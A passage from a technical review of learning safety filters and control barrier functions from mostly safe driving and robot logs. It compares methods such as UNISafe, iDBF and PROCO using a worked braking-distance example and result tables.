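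The critic was flat again in the obstacle test. With 1,000 runs from this demonstrator and no failures, a filter without the uncertainty term had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, while UNISafe scored 0.84. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states that the filter classifies correctly, so a filter that gives every state the same answer scores 0.50. After the researchers added 500 random runs, failures made up 6.7% of the data and both filters scored 0.97. The uncertainty term therefore helps most when failures are rare or missing.

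In this task, a car that had avoided the obstacle could leave the mapped square. The area outside was safe but unfamiliar, so the penalty would have discouraged cars from going there. Seo and colleagues therefore used the car's true position to switch off the penalty outside the square. They could do this because they already knew the area was harmless, which no measure of unfamiliarity could have shown.

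### Pulling a block from a stack

Seo and colleagues also compared UNISafe with four other filters on a simulated robot arm that has to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The world model learned from 3,000 safe and unsafe runs, and each filter supervised the same controller from 1,000 random starting positions. One of the four filters and its world model trained only on successful runs, so every failure was unfamiliar. Another learned from the recorded failures but ignored uncertainty. The other two used a penalty like CQL's instead of an uncertainty measure, and one of them, COMBO, also trained on predicted runs.

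| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Finished safely | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Successes only | 28% | 1% | 71% | 14% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
| UNISafe, randomness not removed | 18% | 28% | 54% | 51% |
| CQL penalty | 33% | 4% | 63% | 2% |
| COMBO penalty | 41% | 12% | 47% | 55% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate. It did better than the filter trained on successes, which shows that recorded failures still help when a method handles unfamiliar states well. But the two safely finished about the same number of tasks, and many of the failures UNISafe prevented became unfinished tasks instead.

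The variant with the lowest failure rate measured unfamiliarity by the ordinary spread of the networks' predictions. Contact between blocks is hard to predict even with plenty of data, so this variant treated it as dangerous. It left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

The COMBO penalty gave the worst overall result, overriding more than half of the controller's actions without reducing the total number of failures. Seo and colleagues explain that adding a penalty directly to the critic's values shifts them, so zero no longer marks the boundary. They had to choose a new cut-off using separate data, and the filter still performed poorly. UNISafe changes h instead, and the update preserves the usual meaning of the value's sign.

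A real robot arm playing Jenga, a game of pulling blocks from a tower, replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and in 8% with UNISafe. Because the test used only bad sequences, it provides little evidence about how often UNISafe blocks good moves.

### What the threshold guarantees

The table for the first car test shows how much the results depend on ε. Seo and colleagues set ε using conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a threshold from held-back data. For each of 500 held-back car runs, they found the uncertainty level that 95% of the steps stayed below. They then used the 476th smallest of these 500 levels as ε. There is then at least a 95% chance that, in a new run from the same source, no more than 5% of the steps exceed ε.

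This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't ensure that the filter will detect danger, because all the held-back runs are assumed to be familiar. An infinitely high threshold would satisfy the guarantee and flag nothing. When the researchers raised their threshold by 0.3, false alarms on familiar data could only become rarer, but the filter missed 57% of the unsafe states. They say that their assurance covers one component, the detection of unfamiliar transitions, and doesn't promise a zero failure rate for the whole system.

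The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as it did in the training data. None of the 1,500 training runs included the zone. The networks' disagreement stayed low across the whole map, including the zone, and UNISafe let the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the camera shows next. When the error grows, the filter considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them. It intervened in time in the slippery zone, but a car has to start slipping before the error appears.

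Takeovers cause a similar problem. The infeasible states recorded just before a rescue are labeled "no violation", and a penalty on unfamiliarity doesn't affect them because they are familiar. Pessimism therefore can't correct these misleading labels, though it can correct a critic that is too optimistic about states outside the log.

### Braking that nobody recorded

Suppose the critic works as intended, classifying every recorded state correctly and rejecting all others. If the driver never braked harder than 2.5 m/s², the car has to stay at least 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, when 10 metres would be enough, and at least 80 metres away at 20 m/s, when 40 would be enough. A car 20 metres from the wall may go no faster than 10 m/s, although it could stop in time from 14 m/s.

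Missing actions matter as much as missing states. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, braking at 3.3 m/s² is just enough to stop. The log contains no braking that hard, so a method limited to recorded actions classifies the state as infeasible, even if someone adds that state to the log. UNISafe can consider harder braking, but it counts the action as a failure if its networks' predictions of the outcome disagree. A recorded emergency stop on an empty road would help only if the networks all predicted that the brakes work the same way near a wall. *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, which keeps a policy close to recorded safe behaviour, also warns that restricting the policy to safe states may limit performance.

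This kind of shrinkage can also reduce safety. Suppose a gust of wind or a late sensor reading puts the car 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. All the familiar actions lead to a crash, and the filter rejects full braking as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues add a rule for such cases. If even the fallback action has an uncertain outcome, the system halts and asks a person for help. A robot arm next to a tower of blocks can usually halt without harm, but a moving car has to brake to halt, and the filter has already rejected the full braking it needs.

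### How much a method can recover

Wang and Zhang prove a theorem that describes exactly which part of the feasible region a log can protect. In each round, their shrinking sets keep a state if at least a share p_min of the recorded behaviour there leads safely to a surviving state. In the experiments, p_min is 0.1. The theorem considers any set C of safe states in which the recorded behaviour stays inside C with a probability of at least α. It assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the classifier overestimates the share by at most ε₊ and underestimates it by at most ε₋. If

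ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

then every round keeps all of C. It also removes every state from which a violation is unavoidable within that number of steps.

The proof has two cases. If a state belongs to C, the true share is at least α, so the estimate is at least α − ε₋ and the state passes. If no action from a state leads into the surviving set, the true share is zero, so the estimate is at most ε₊ and the state fails.

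For the cautious driver, C can be the whole region d ≥ v²/5, because every recorded action stays inside it and α is 1. The theorem therefore guarantees that the method keeps this region, but at 10 m/s the method may still remove any state between 10 and 20 metres.

If C is the entire feasible region, the method recovers it exactly. With p_min = 0.1 and an underestimate of up to 0.05, this requires drivers to have chosen a safe continuation at least 15% of the time in every feasible state, including the last one from which full braking still works, and few operators would drive like that. Even with bold drivers, the condition fails if only one in ten braked in time at 12 metres, and the method may then exclude that state although the log contains a successful stop.

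Because removals are permanent, one small error can spread along a whole run. Suppose a car can only just stop before a wall, and in each state along the way, 12% of the recorded actions continue full braking while the rest lead to a crash. The classifier underestimates this share as 9% in one state and removes that state in round 5. In round 6, the braking action that leads to the removed state no longer counts as safe. The preceding state's share of safe actions therefore falls from 12% to zero, and that state is removed too. With steps of a tenth of a second, 20 rounds can carry the error back through two seconds of driving.

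Wang and Zhang protect states that are followed by enough safe steps, but the protection lasts only as long as the recording. A state followed by 15 safe steps loses its protection after round 15, while training on the benchmark runs for at least 20 rounds. When Wang and Zhang removed the protection on eight robot tasks, the average reward fell and the average cost rose.

Raising p_min had mixed effects. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising it from 0.005 to 0.2 lowered both cost and reward, but at 0.3 the reward fell further and the cost went back up. For a car driving in a circle, values above 0.1 lowered the reward and hardly changed the cost. A plausible explanation is that a smaller region makes the controller use its backup more often. The backup replaces an action that fails the safety check with the candidate that has the lowest predicted cost, and a policy that always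 chose this way had a higher cost than the full method. Excluding states needlessly can therefore make a system more dangerous if a worse policy takes over.

### Measuring what a filter excludes

When a grid computation gives the true boundary, researchers can easily measure how many safe states a method excludes. In Wang and Zhang's obstacle test, FISOR excluded 5.5% of the safe states and the shrinking sets excluded only 0.62%, but the log for that test covered both sides of the boundary. UNISafe excluded 7% of the safe states in its test without failures. Larger systems have no such reference, so researchers use indirect measures.

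Tayal and colleagues argue that conservative barriers such as Tabbara and Sibai's greatly underestimate the true safe region. They train their own barrier with the discounted update and a lopsided average over recorded outcomes, much as FISOR trains its value function. For a simulated car near a round obstacle, they report "safe set volumes" of 81.9% for an ordinary neural barrier, 90.1% for FISOR, 90.9% for the conservative barrier and 92.6% for their own.

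According to the appendix, these numbers don't measure the size of each learned region. They come from starting the car in more than 100,000 random states and checking whether each controller kept it safe. The measured volume falls if a region is so large that the car crashes, but it may not fall if the region is too small, so it can't show whether safe states were needlessly excluded. In the wall example, a gate that requires 20 metres at 10 m/s classifies 12 metres as infeasible. A car that starts there under this gate brakes fully at once and stops in time, so the start still adds to the volume.

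The comparison therefore mainly measures how well the controllers avoid collisions, and by that measure the conservative barrier came within two percentage points of the best. Even a perfect controller would score below 100%, because the obstacle alone covers about 3% of the area.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure exclusion directly, though they study a different cause. A filter that works on latent states can't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one if the world model maps both to the same latent state. They divide the latent states and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe recorded steps whose cell also contains a hazard. A hazard is an action during which the system hits something, or after which it hits something even if it brakes.

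Suppose a cell contains 30 safe steps and one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to reject all 31 to avoid accepting the hazard. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe steps that such a filter can reject while accepting no recorded hazard.

They tested this on a simulated ball that a planner steers through a maze. One block in the maze is placed at random, and only the camera shows where it is. They compared three filters. The first used the latent state of an ordinary world model, the second used a world model whose training also included safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of hazards.

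| Latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7% when using the separate encoder.

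The refusals are far below the overlap because the deployed filters use classifiers that can separate safe steps from hazards within a cell, and because the filters may accept a few hazards. The overlap also depends on cell size. For the separate encoder, it was 52–54% with half as many latent cells and 37% with twice as many. The overlap is useful for comparing latent states at the same resolution, but it poorly predicts how many actions a real filter will refuse.

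The ordinary world model's latent state kept almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one and a hazard in the other. The filter on this latent state made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. It accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but 15% of those the block caused, even though it refused nearly a third of all safe actions.

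Mootz and colleagues set their threshold from the scores of recorded hazards, so it limits missed dangers, unlike the threshold in UNISafe. But neither their threshold nor the overlap works on the cautious driver's log, because no cell in that log contains a hazard. The overlap is therefore zero even for a latent state that has lost information about the wall, and there are no hazard scores from which to set a threshold.

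## Can invented negative examples replace recorded ones?

A penalty on unfamiliar states makes a barrier more cautious near the edge of the logged data, but it doesn't supply the missing unsafe examples. Several methods create those examples artificially and train on them as if they were recorded. With no recorded violations to base the labels on, methods that learn from logs of safe driving usually rely on the driver's habits and label anything the driver didn't do as unsafe.

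### Unlikely actions, one step ahead

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, train a barrier function this way from safe runs alone. Their method, iDBF, assumes that every recorded state is feasible, which rules out logs with takeovers just before a crash. It creates each synthetic negative in four steps:

1. Fit a model of the recorded actions. For each state, the model gives a probability density over actions. For the cautious driver at 20 metres and 10 m/s, most of the density lies near braking at 2.5 m/s².
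2. Draw random actions in a recorded state and keep those whose density is below a threshold p. Coasting would be one of them.
3. Use a dynamics model to predict where each of these actions leads in one time step. After coasting for a tenth of a second, the car is 19 metres from the wall, still at 10 m/s.
4. Label that state unsafe.

Castañeda and colleagues predict only one step ahead to keep the negatives close to the recorded states, because nearby negatives help a classifier learn a boundary more than distant ones do.

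Training then fits the barrier B with the usual three loss terms, using the synthetic negatives in place of recorded unsafe states. The first term pushes B below zero at recorded states and the second pushes it above zero at the negatives, each by a small margin. The third applies the barrier condition to every recorded action, not only the safest, so that the filter permits as much as the log supports. At run time, the filter takes the controller's proposed action and finds the closest one that meets the barrier condition.

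Castañeda and colleagues tested iDBF on two simulated tasks in which the filter's only input is camera images. In the navigation task, a round robot moves through a ten-metre room with a square obstacle in the middle, and its controller drives it straight toward the goal. In the driving task, a car follows a corridor with four right-angled turns, and its controller never steers. The table compares iDBF with two simpler filters, each at the threshold that gave it the fewest collisions. "Intervention" is the sum of the squared differences between the controller's actions and the filter's.

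| Filter | Navigation: time in collision | Navigation: intervention | Driving: time in collision | Driving: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72% | 0 | 81.00% | 0 |
| iDBF | 0.28% | 109 | 1.56% | 278 |
| Likely actions only | 2.48% | 189 | 8.78% | 751 |
| Low model disagreement only | 42.88% | 53 | 78.60% | 43 |

(In the navigation task, time outside the room also counts as time in collision.)

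The filter that allows only likely actions uses the same action model as iDBF and received the true state instead of images. It still did worse and intervened more, because it evaluates each action by itself. iDBF's barrier also limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the logged data, so it can begin a turn before the car reaches the corner.

These results come from only 20 simulated runs per task, and the navigation log suited the method unusually well. Castañeda and colleagues generated 5,000 two-second runs with random actions and kept only those without collisions. In open space, the log has movement in all directions. Close to the obstacle, it lacks movements towards the obstacle because the runs that made them collided. The robot can also stop almost at once, so nearly every state outside the obstacle is feasible. "Unlikely" and "unsafe" therefore mean almost the same thing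 in this log. The driving log was much sparser, with 450 five-second segments of human driving.

### The same method with 5.8% success

Tabbara and Sibai retested iDBF as a baseline for their conservative barrier. In their navigation task, a robot must reach a goal without touching a round obstacle. They used three controllers: one that heads for the goal (PD), one that imitates the whole log, and one that imitates only its safe runs. The ordinary barrier was trained on recorded unsafe states. Each cell gives the share of runs that reached the goal, then the share with a collision.

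| Task and controller | No filter | Ordinary barrier | iDBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position known, PD | – | 91.6% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Position known, imitates all runs | 96.2% / 21.8% | 95.2% / 0% | 9.6% / 3.4% |
| Position known, imitates safe runs | 93.6% / 6.4% | 93.8% / 0% | 7.8% / 0% |
| Images only, PD | – | 34% / 20% | 94% / 80% |
| Images only, imitates all runs | 98% / 36% | 68% / 6% | 96% / 14% |
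| Images only, imitates safe runs | 92% / 22% | 78% / 16% | 98% / 10% |

With a known position, iDBF averaged 5.8% success and 34.5% collisions. Almost all the collisions happened with the PD controller. With the other two controllers, the robot rarely hit anything but hardly ever reached its goal.

Tabbara and Sibai attribute this to the spacing of the recorded runs. A negative sampled beside one safe run can land on a state that another run visited safely, so the barrier is trained with both labels for the same state. Such conflicts are very likely in their setup, where the log holds 2,000 runs and the test starts come from a square 23 units wide. If the recorded runs fill that square and cover ten units each, neighbouring paths are about 0.03 units apart, while a single step can move the robot 0.3 units in each direction. The robot was also steering towards a goal during recording, so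 in most places it moved in roughly one direction. Nearly every sideways action is therefore unlikely under the log and produces a negative that lands on a neighbouring run.

The loss settles such conflicts by a kind of majority vote. Suppose a small area contains a share s of all recorded states and a share n of all negatives. With the weights and margins that Tabbara and Sibai used, and leaving out the term for the barrier condition, the area contributes

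1.0·s·(0.2 + B) + 1.2·n·(0.2 − B)

for any B between −0.2 and 0.2. This is a straight line in B, so the best value is at one end. If n is less than about 83% of s, B goes to −0.2 and the area counts as safe. Otherwise B goes to 0.2 and the area counts as unsafe. When dense runs surround themselves with negatives, n is close to s nearly everywhere, and the barrier can come out positive across the whole map. The filter then overrides almost everything the controller does, which would explain why so few runs reached the goal.

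The image version of the task fits this account. Tabbara and Sibai argue that its recorded runs lie further apart, so fewer negatives land on safe states. For the two imitating controllers, iDBF cut collisions from an average of 29% to 12% and kept success above 95%. The average collision rate over all three controllers is 34.7%, but that includes the PD controller, which they didn't test without a filter.

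### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

The threshold p controls the number of negatives. If p is zero, no action counts as unlikely, so the barrier has only safe examples and gives every state the same value. If p is very high, every sampled action produces a negative. Tabbara and Sibai report that with a large value such as 0.1, they often had to retune the other weights to keep the barrier from becoming constant.

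A suitable threshold p also depends on how widely the action model spreads its density. Suppose the model describes the cautious driver's braking at 20 metres as a bell curve around 2.5 m/s². If the standard deviation is 0.1, a threshold of 0.1 classes any braking outside 2.2–2.8 m/s² as unlikely, and lowering the threshold to 10⁻⁸ only widens this range to about 1.9–3.1. But if the model fits a standard deviation of 0.5 to the same driver, everything from coasting to full braking stays above a threshold of 10⁻⁸, so neither extreme produces a negative. Small differences in how well the action model fits can therefore matter more than large changes in p.

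On two speed tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, Tabbara and Sibai trained three barriers per task and picked the best threshold for each (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹² for the swimming robot). Even so, the swimming robot's average cost rose from 1.49 times the limit without a filter to 5.1 times with iDBF. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, it rose from 0.74 to 2.23 times the limit. A larger network lowered Hopper's cost at every threshold they tried, but never below the cost without a filter.

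They also tried labelling every sampled next state unsafe, whatever its density. For the swimmer, this raised the average cost to between 6.6 and 6.9. For Hopper, it gave the smaller network a lower average cost (1.02) than any of three fixed thresholds did (1.30 to 2.50). Because there is no consistent trend, a designer would have to compare thresholds by running the filter or by testing it on recorded violations, and neither is possible with only a log of safe driving.

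Tayal and colleagues got much better results from iDBF. On their simulated car with a round obstacle, 92.87% of episodes were safe with the filter and 48.92% without it. Their log came from 1,500 runs with uniformly random starts and steering, so it covered nearly the whole map. But many of those runs must also have hit the obstacle, so the test provides little evidence about how iDBF would perform with a log that has no violations. An ordinary neural barrier reached 92.48%, which differs from the iDBF result by less than the variation between repeated trials.

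The two teams even disagree about the direction of the error. Tayal and colleagues found that iDBF was often so restrictive on the Safety-Gymnasium speed tasks that it held the robots back. Tabbara and Sibai tested it on two of these tasks and found that the average reward rose along with the cost, so the robots were moving faster than they did without a filter. Both teams used logs from the same benchmark collection. The method evidently depends heavily on details of training, and neither comparison shows how well it would work if someone who knows it well tuned it.

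### Points around the edge of the data

An older approach places the negative examples geometrically and needs no action model. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) draw a small ball around every recorded state and treat the union of the balls as the covered region. They then fill a thin layer around this region with artificial points and require the barrier function B to be positive there. At the recorded states, B must be negative and the recorded actions must satisfy the barrier condition.

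Unlike iDBF, this method comes with a guarantee. If the dynamics are known, the points are dense enough, and B and its rate of change don't vary too steeply between points, then the learned safe set lies inside the covered region and some action always keeps the system in that set. In the paper's two-dimensional example, B must be at least 0.3 at the artificial points, and every place in the layer is within 0.033 of one. B therefore stays above zero throughout the layer as long as it changes by less than 9 per unit of distance.

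A log with a takeover would probably fail these checks. If the conditions hold, the learned set can't contain an infeasible state such as 8 metres at 10 m/s. iDBF only penalises violations of the same barrier condition at sampled states, and Castañeda and colleagues give no guarantee.

The drawback is a small safe set. In the two-dimensional example, the true safety rule is only that neither coordinate may exceed 1. The demonstrations ran in circles of radius 0.27 to 0.33 around the origin, with some extra samples on either side. The learned safe set is a ring between radius 0.23 and 0.40. Even the hole in the middle of the ring, far from any violation, received negatives. Robey and colleagues call the need for negatives there counter-intuitive and describe when they can be left out. A region needs no negatives if every path from it to a violation passes through the learned safe set, because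 the controller will stop the system on the way.

Part of the shrinkage comes from the barrier's smoothness. Because its slope is limited, B needs some distance to rise from a negative value at the recorded states to a positive one in the layer. Robey and colleagues therefore leave a buffer by not requiring B to be negative at the outermost recorded states. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021), an extension to noisy sensors and imperfect models, keeps this buffer and notes that it makes the function smoother but the safe set smaller.

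The number of points needed to cover a region this densely also grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is what limits classical grid methods. With 60 points along each axis, six variables need about 47 billion points. For a six-variable task with two aircraft, Robey and colleagues sampled the negatives using the known rule that the aircraft must keep a minimum distance, rather than from the edge of the data, so the negatives no longer depended on the log.

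### Labels for the moments before a crash

Some logs contain crashes but no reliable label for the states just before them. Suppose a driver coasts into a wall at 10 m/s. The state 5 metres from the wall was already infeasible, but at 15 metres the car could still have stopped. If the log records a state every 0.2 seconds, marking the last nine as unsafe would put the boundary at 18 metres instead of 10.

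Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, leave those nine states unlabelled and estimate their labels during training. A network proposes the action that should lead to the safest familiar state, and a dynamics model predicts the result. They label the original state safe if the predicted state is familiar and the barrier classifies it as safe, and unsafe otherwise. To judge familiarity, they train two classifiers with different thresholds for calling a state safe, and treat a state as unfamiliar if the two disagree. The labelling starts only after the first tenth of training, when the barrier has learned something from the labelled states.

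This method can move the boundary beyond the states a driver usually visits. Suppose the log combines the cautious driver's runs with a number of crashes. From 19 metres and 10 m/s, full braking for 0.2 seconds brings the car to 17.1 metres and 9 m/s. The cautious driver keeps only 16.2 metres at that speed, so the next state is familiar and safe, and 19 metres at 10 m/s gets the label "safe" although this driver never went there. At 10 m/s, the first round of labelling can move the boundary from 20 metres to 18.1. If the crash runs also supply states at lower speeds, later rounds can use these labels to move it further towards 10 metres.

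Yu and colleagues tested their method on a real wheeled robot among pedestrians. It succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, compared with 14 for an ordinary neural barrier and 26 for the best standard navigation program they tried. They attribute their method's failures to pedestrian movements that were missing from the log.

The log for this robot had 40 minutes of manual driving, 25 of them deliberate failures. Without those failures, the barrier and the familiarity classifiers would train only on safe states, so they could all give the same output everywhere and label any unlabelled state "safe". Yu and colleagues suggest that the failures help so much because runs whose safe label is certain may come from drivers who keep well back from the true boundary, while the uncertain runs often cross it.

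### When "not done" means "not safe"

Both iDBF and the layer around the data treat a behaviour's absence from the log as evidence that it is unsafe. This works if the log covers nearly all safe behaviour, as the random runs did in Castañeda and colleagues' navigation task.

At 10 m/s, the cautious driver's negatives start 20 metres from the wall. The coasting step described earlier puts one at 19 metres, where the car still has 9 metres more than it needs to stop. Above 1 m/s, coasting for a tenth of a second from the edge of this driver's log always leaves the car able to stop, so nearly all the negatives from coasting have the wrong label. The resulting filter would still prevent the car from hitting the wall, because it would keep the car at least as far back as the driver did.

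Hard braking shows a different fault. The driver never brakes at 5 m/s², so iDBF counts full braking at 20 metres as unlikely. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the car is about 19 metres from the wall at 9.5 m/s. The driver has often been at that distance and speed, since the habitual limit at 9.5 m/s is 18.05 metres. The safest available action has therefore produced a negative example at a state the data already records as safe, as in Tabbara and Sibai's navigation task.

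States far beyond the edge get no label. One step from 20 metres reaches only 19, so the barrier's value at 8 metres, where the car really can't stop, is an extrapolation. If a late sensor reading lets the car pass through the layer of negatives, the training doesn't ensure that B is positive on the other side.

Inferring a constraint first doesn't remove the problem. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, from October 2025, infers a constraint from demonstrations and uses it to produce the safety labels. Those labels therefore depend on what the demonstrators avoided, and for the cautious driver an inferred constraint is also at 20 metres.

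With bold drivers who brake fully at 10 metres, the same procedures would put the negatives just inside the true boundary. But a few bold drivers may not be enough for iDBF. Suppose one driver in a hundred coasts past 20 metres at 10 m/s and stops safely later. If the action model gives coasting a weight of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², its density is about 0.04. That is below a threshold of 0.1, so coasting still counts as unlikely, and iDBF puts a negative at 19 metres, on the path of a run that ended safely.

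## Can a written rule and a dynamics model supply the boundary?

We can calculate how far from a wall a car must brake without crashing one. If the brakes can slow the car by 5 m/s², it needs v²/10 metres to stop, and that formula gives the whole boundary. Synthetic negatives based on a driver's habits put the boundary wherever the driver happened to turn back. At 10 m/s, the formula instead marks 8 metres as infeasible because the car would hit the wall, and 15 metres as feasible even if no driver ever braked that late.

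The calculation needs a safety rule, which defines a violation, and a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A safe log can help build the dynamics model, because every recorded step shows how the car responds to the pedals. But the log contains no example of a violation, so the rule has to come from another source.

*AnySafe* (2025) completely separates the constraint from the dynamics. A robot's world model learns the dynamics from a log, and the user supplies the constraint at run time as an image of the situation to avoid. When the safety filter is trained, any image from the log can serve as the constraint, but an image of a failure that the log never shows would still be outside the filter's training data.

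A safe log doesn't cover all of the dynamics either. Suppose the cautious driver never pressed the brake pedal more than halfway, which slows the car at 2.5 m/s². Models that fit this log equally well can predict different decelerations for the full pedal. A straight line through the data predicts 5 m/s², which would stop the car from 10 m/s in 10 metres. If the tyres slip under hard braking and deliver only 3.5 m/s², the car needs 14 metres. If a learned model predicts 6 m/s² but the brakes deliver 5, the model puts the boundary at 8.3 metres, and a car that waits until then to brake hits the wall at about 4 m/s.

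### When the rule and the dynamics are both known

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* tests the calculation on a simulated racing car with a five-variable state, using a boundary computed on a grid as the true one. A neural network trained on the exact equations of motion had a false-safe rate of 0.00% and wrongly excluded 0.21%. For a network that learned from simulator runs with the discounted update, the corresponding rates were 1.45% and 5.89%. A hand-derived barrier formula of a type that ignores limits on steering and acceleration had a false-safe rate of 25.5%, and its car failed to stay safe in 32 of 100 runs.

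Training can fail even when the equations are correct. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports results for networks trained only with a physics-informed loss, which penalises outputs that break the governing equations. For three systems, including a drone and part of a four-legged robot, the predicted safe set was empty. For a landing rocket, more than half of the states the network classified as safe led to violations. The network for a racing car also trained on the outcomes of simulated runs, which made training more stable.

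### From a sentence to a cost function

Xue and colleagues designed PROCO for cases where the rule is written only as a sentence and the dynamics must be learned from the log. A large language model first turns the sentence into a program. The prompt contains a description of each number in the state, the rule in plain words, and a request for a function somewhat stricter than the rule. The model returns a few lines of Python that output 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one.

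PROCO then checks that the function marks as unsafe all 100 real violations that the researchers kept for this purpose, and between 10% and 30% of the safe log. If the function fails either check, PROCO sends the percentage back to the language model to get a new version, up to ten times. If no version passes, PROCO uses the one that came closest.

In one task, a robot must push a box while staying at least 0.3 metres from hazards and not touching any pillars. The first function marked states within 0.3 metres of a hazard or 0.45 metres of a pillar, which made up 2% of the safe log. The second used distances of 0.6 and 0.75 metres and marked 40% of the log. The third used intermediate distances of 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

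The recorded violations can also show what the written rule leaves out. The two-legged Walker2d robot must not exceed a speed of 2.3415. The state records the speed at the end of each step, but the robot can break the limit during the step, so a function with a 5% margin missed two of the 100 violations and one with a 10% margin missed one. The final version has a margin of 15%.

The check on the safe log makes the rule depend on the operator. Suppose a driver's recorded distances are spread evenly between 5 and 50 metres from the wall. A function that uses only distance has to mark everything within 9.5 metres to reach 10% of the log. If a bolder driver's distances are spread evenly between 1 and 50 metres, 5.9 metres is enough. The more careful driver gets the stricter rule, even though the car and the wall are the same.

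Language models seem able to translate simple rules into functions. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model wrote many barrier functions for a lane-keeping rule, and a simulated car drove safely with them, although its controller could adapt while driving. Xue and colleagues point out that a person could write PROCO's function instead. Either way, the state must contain whatever the rule refers to. A rule about ice is useless if the log has no measure of grip. PROCO also can't yet handle tasks where the state is a camera image.

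### Predicting one step ahead

PROCO learns the dynamics by training seven neural networks on the safe log and keeping the five that best predict held-out steps. It then takes recorded states, adds random noise to the current policy's action, and predicts the next state with each of the five networks. If the strict function marks any of these predictions as unsafe, PROCO counts the transition as a violation.

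PROCO keeps only the predicted runs that contain a violation. If a network wrongly predicts that a car will jump through an obstacle to safety, the critic never trains on that run. The error can still do harm, because the critic misses a violation it should have trained on.

The strict function also relabels the log itself. The critic trains on the relabelled log and the predicted violations together. For the predicted ones, it uses a worst-case version of FISOR's update:

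Q(s,a) = (1−γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), the highest V(s′) among the networks' predictions}.

If four networks predict that the car stops in time and the fifth predicts a crash, the crash determines the value. V still comes from the lopsided average over actions. The policy and the reward critic train only on the original log, so errors in the dynamics model affect the policy only through the safety critic.

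The theory allows longer predictions, but in the main experiments PROCO predicts only one step, which limits the logs it can help with. Suppose a car coasts towards the wall at 10 m/s and a test engineer stops it with a cable half a metre away. One predicted step of a tenth of a second puts the car in the wall, and the update passes the positive value back along the recorded approach. If the recording ends at 8 metres, the predicted step reaches only 7 metres, so the prediction would help only if the strict function marked states 7 metres from the wall as unsafe.

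The cautious driver's log is even harder for PROCO to use. At 10 m/s, one step from the recorded state closest to the wall ends 19 metres away from it. The test logs were easier because they still contained the states leading up to the deleted violations.

### Why the theory favours short predictions

Xue and colleagues prove that the worst-case update still converges, and that its values are at least as high as those from any single network in the ensemble. Their next theorem assumes that any sequence of actions from an infeasible state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, H, and that the networks' predictions always include the true next state. If both assumptions hold and γ is close enough to 1, every action in an infeasible state gets a positive value.

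The first assumption is reasonable for a car with a top speed, since a car that can't stop in time will soon hit the wall. They concede that the second rarely holds in practice. They therefore replace it with a limit δ on how far the predicted probabilities may differ from the true ones in a single step. They also assume that a difference between two distributions of states changes the expected h by at most K times that difference. The value of any action in an infeasible state is then at least

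(1−γ^t)·h_min + γ^t·E[h(s_t)] − γ^t·t·K·δ,

where t is the step within the horizon at which the expected h is highest, and h_min is the value for a safe state. The first two terms describe how far back a violation reaches under discounting. The last subtracts the model error, which grows with the number of steps.

Suppose h is −1 for safe states and 25 for violations, so K is 26, and let γ be 0.99 and δ be 0.05. If a crash is certain after one step, the bound is about 23.5. If the crash is certain after ten steps, the bound is 10.8, and at 19 steps it is barely above zero. At 20 steps it is negative and guarantees nothing. With a perfect model, the bound would stay positive for up to 324 steps.

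(Xue and colleagues define δ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the bound needs total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. A divergence of 0.05 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.16, so the formula as they state it is too optimistic.)

A strict function raises the bound by making the violation happen sooner. A car that starts 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and brakes fully hits the wall after 12 steps. If the function marks everything within 5 metres of the wall as unsafe, the car enters the marked zone after 4 steps, and the bound rises from about 8 to 19. But the boundary at 10 m/s also moves from 10 metres to 15, so the function needlessly excludes every state in between.

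### Fifteen safe tasks and much less reward

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to six existing methods and tested them on their 17 tasks without violations. Each cell in the table gives the result before and after adding PROCO, with costs again divided by a limit of ten unsafe steps per run.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 → 0.14 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 |
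| CAPS | 0.38 → 0.11 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38 → 0.19 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 |
| CPQ | 0.39 → 0.09 | 17.58 → 4.33 | 1 → 4 |
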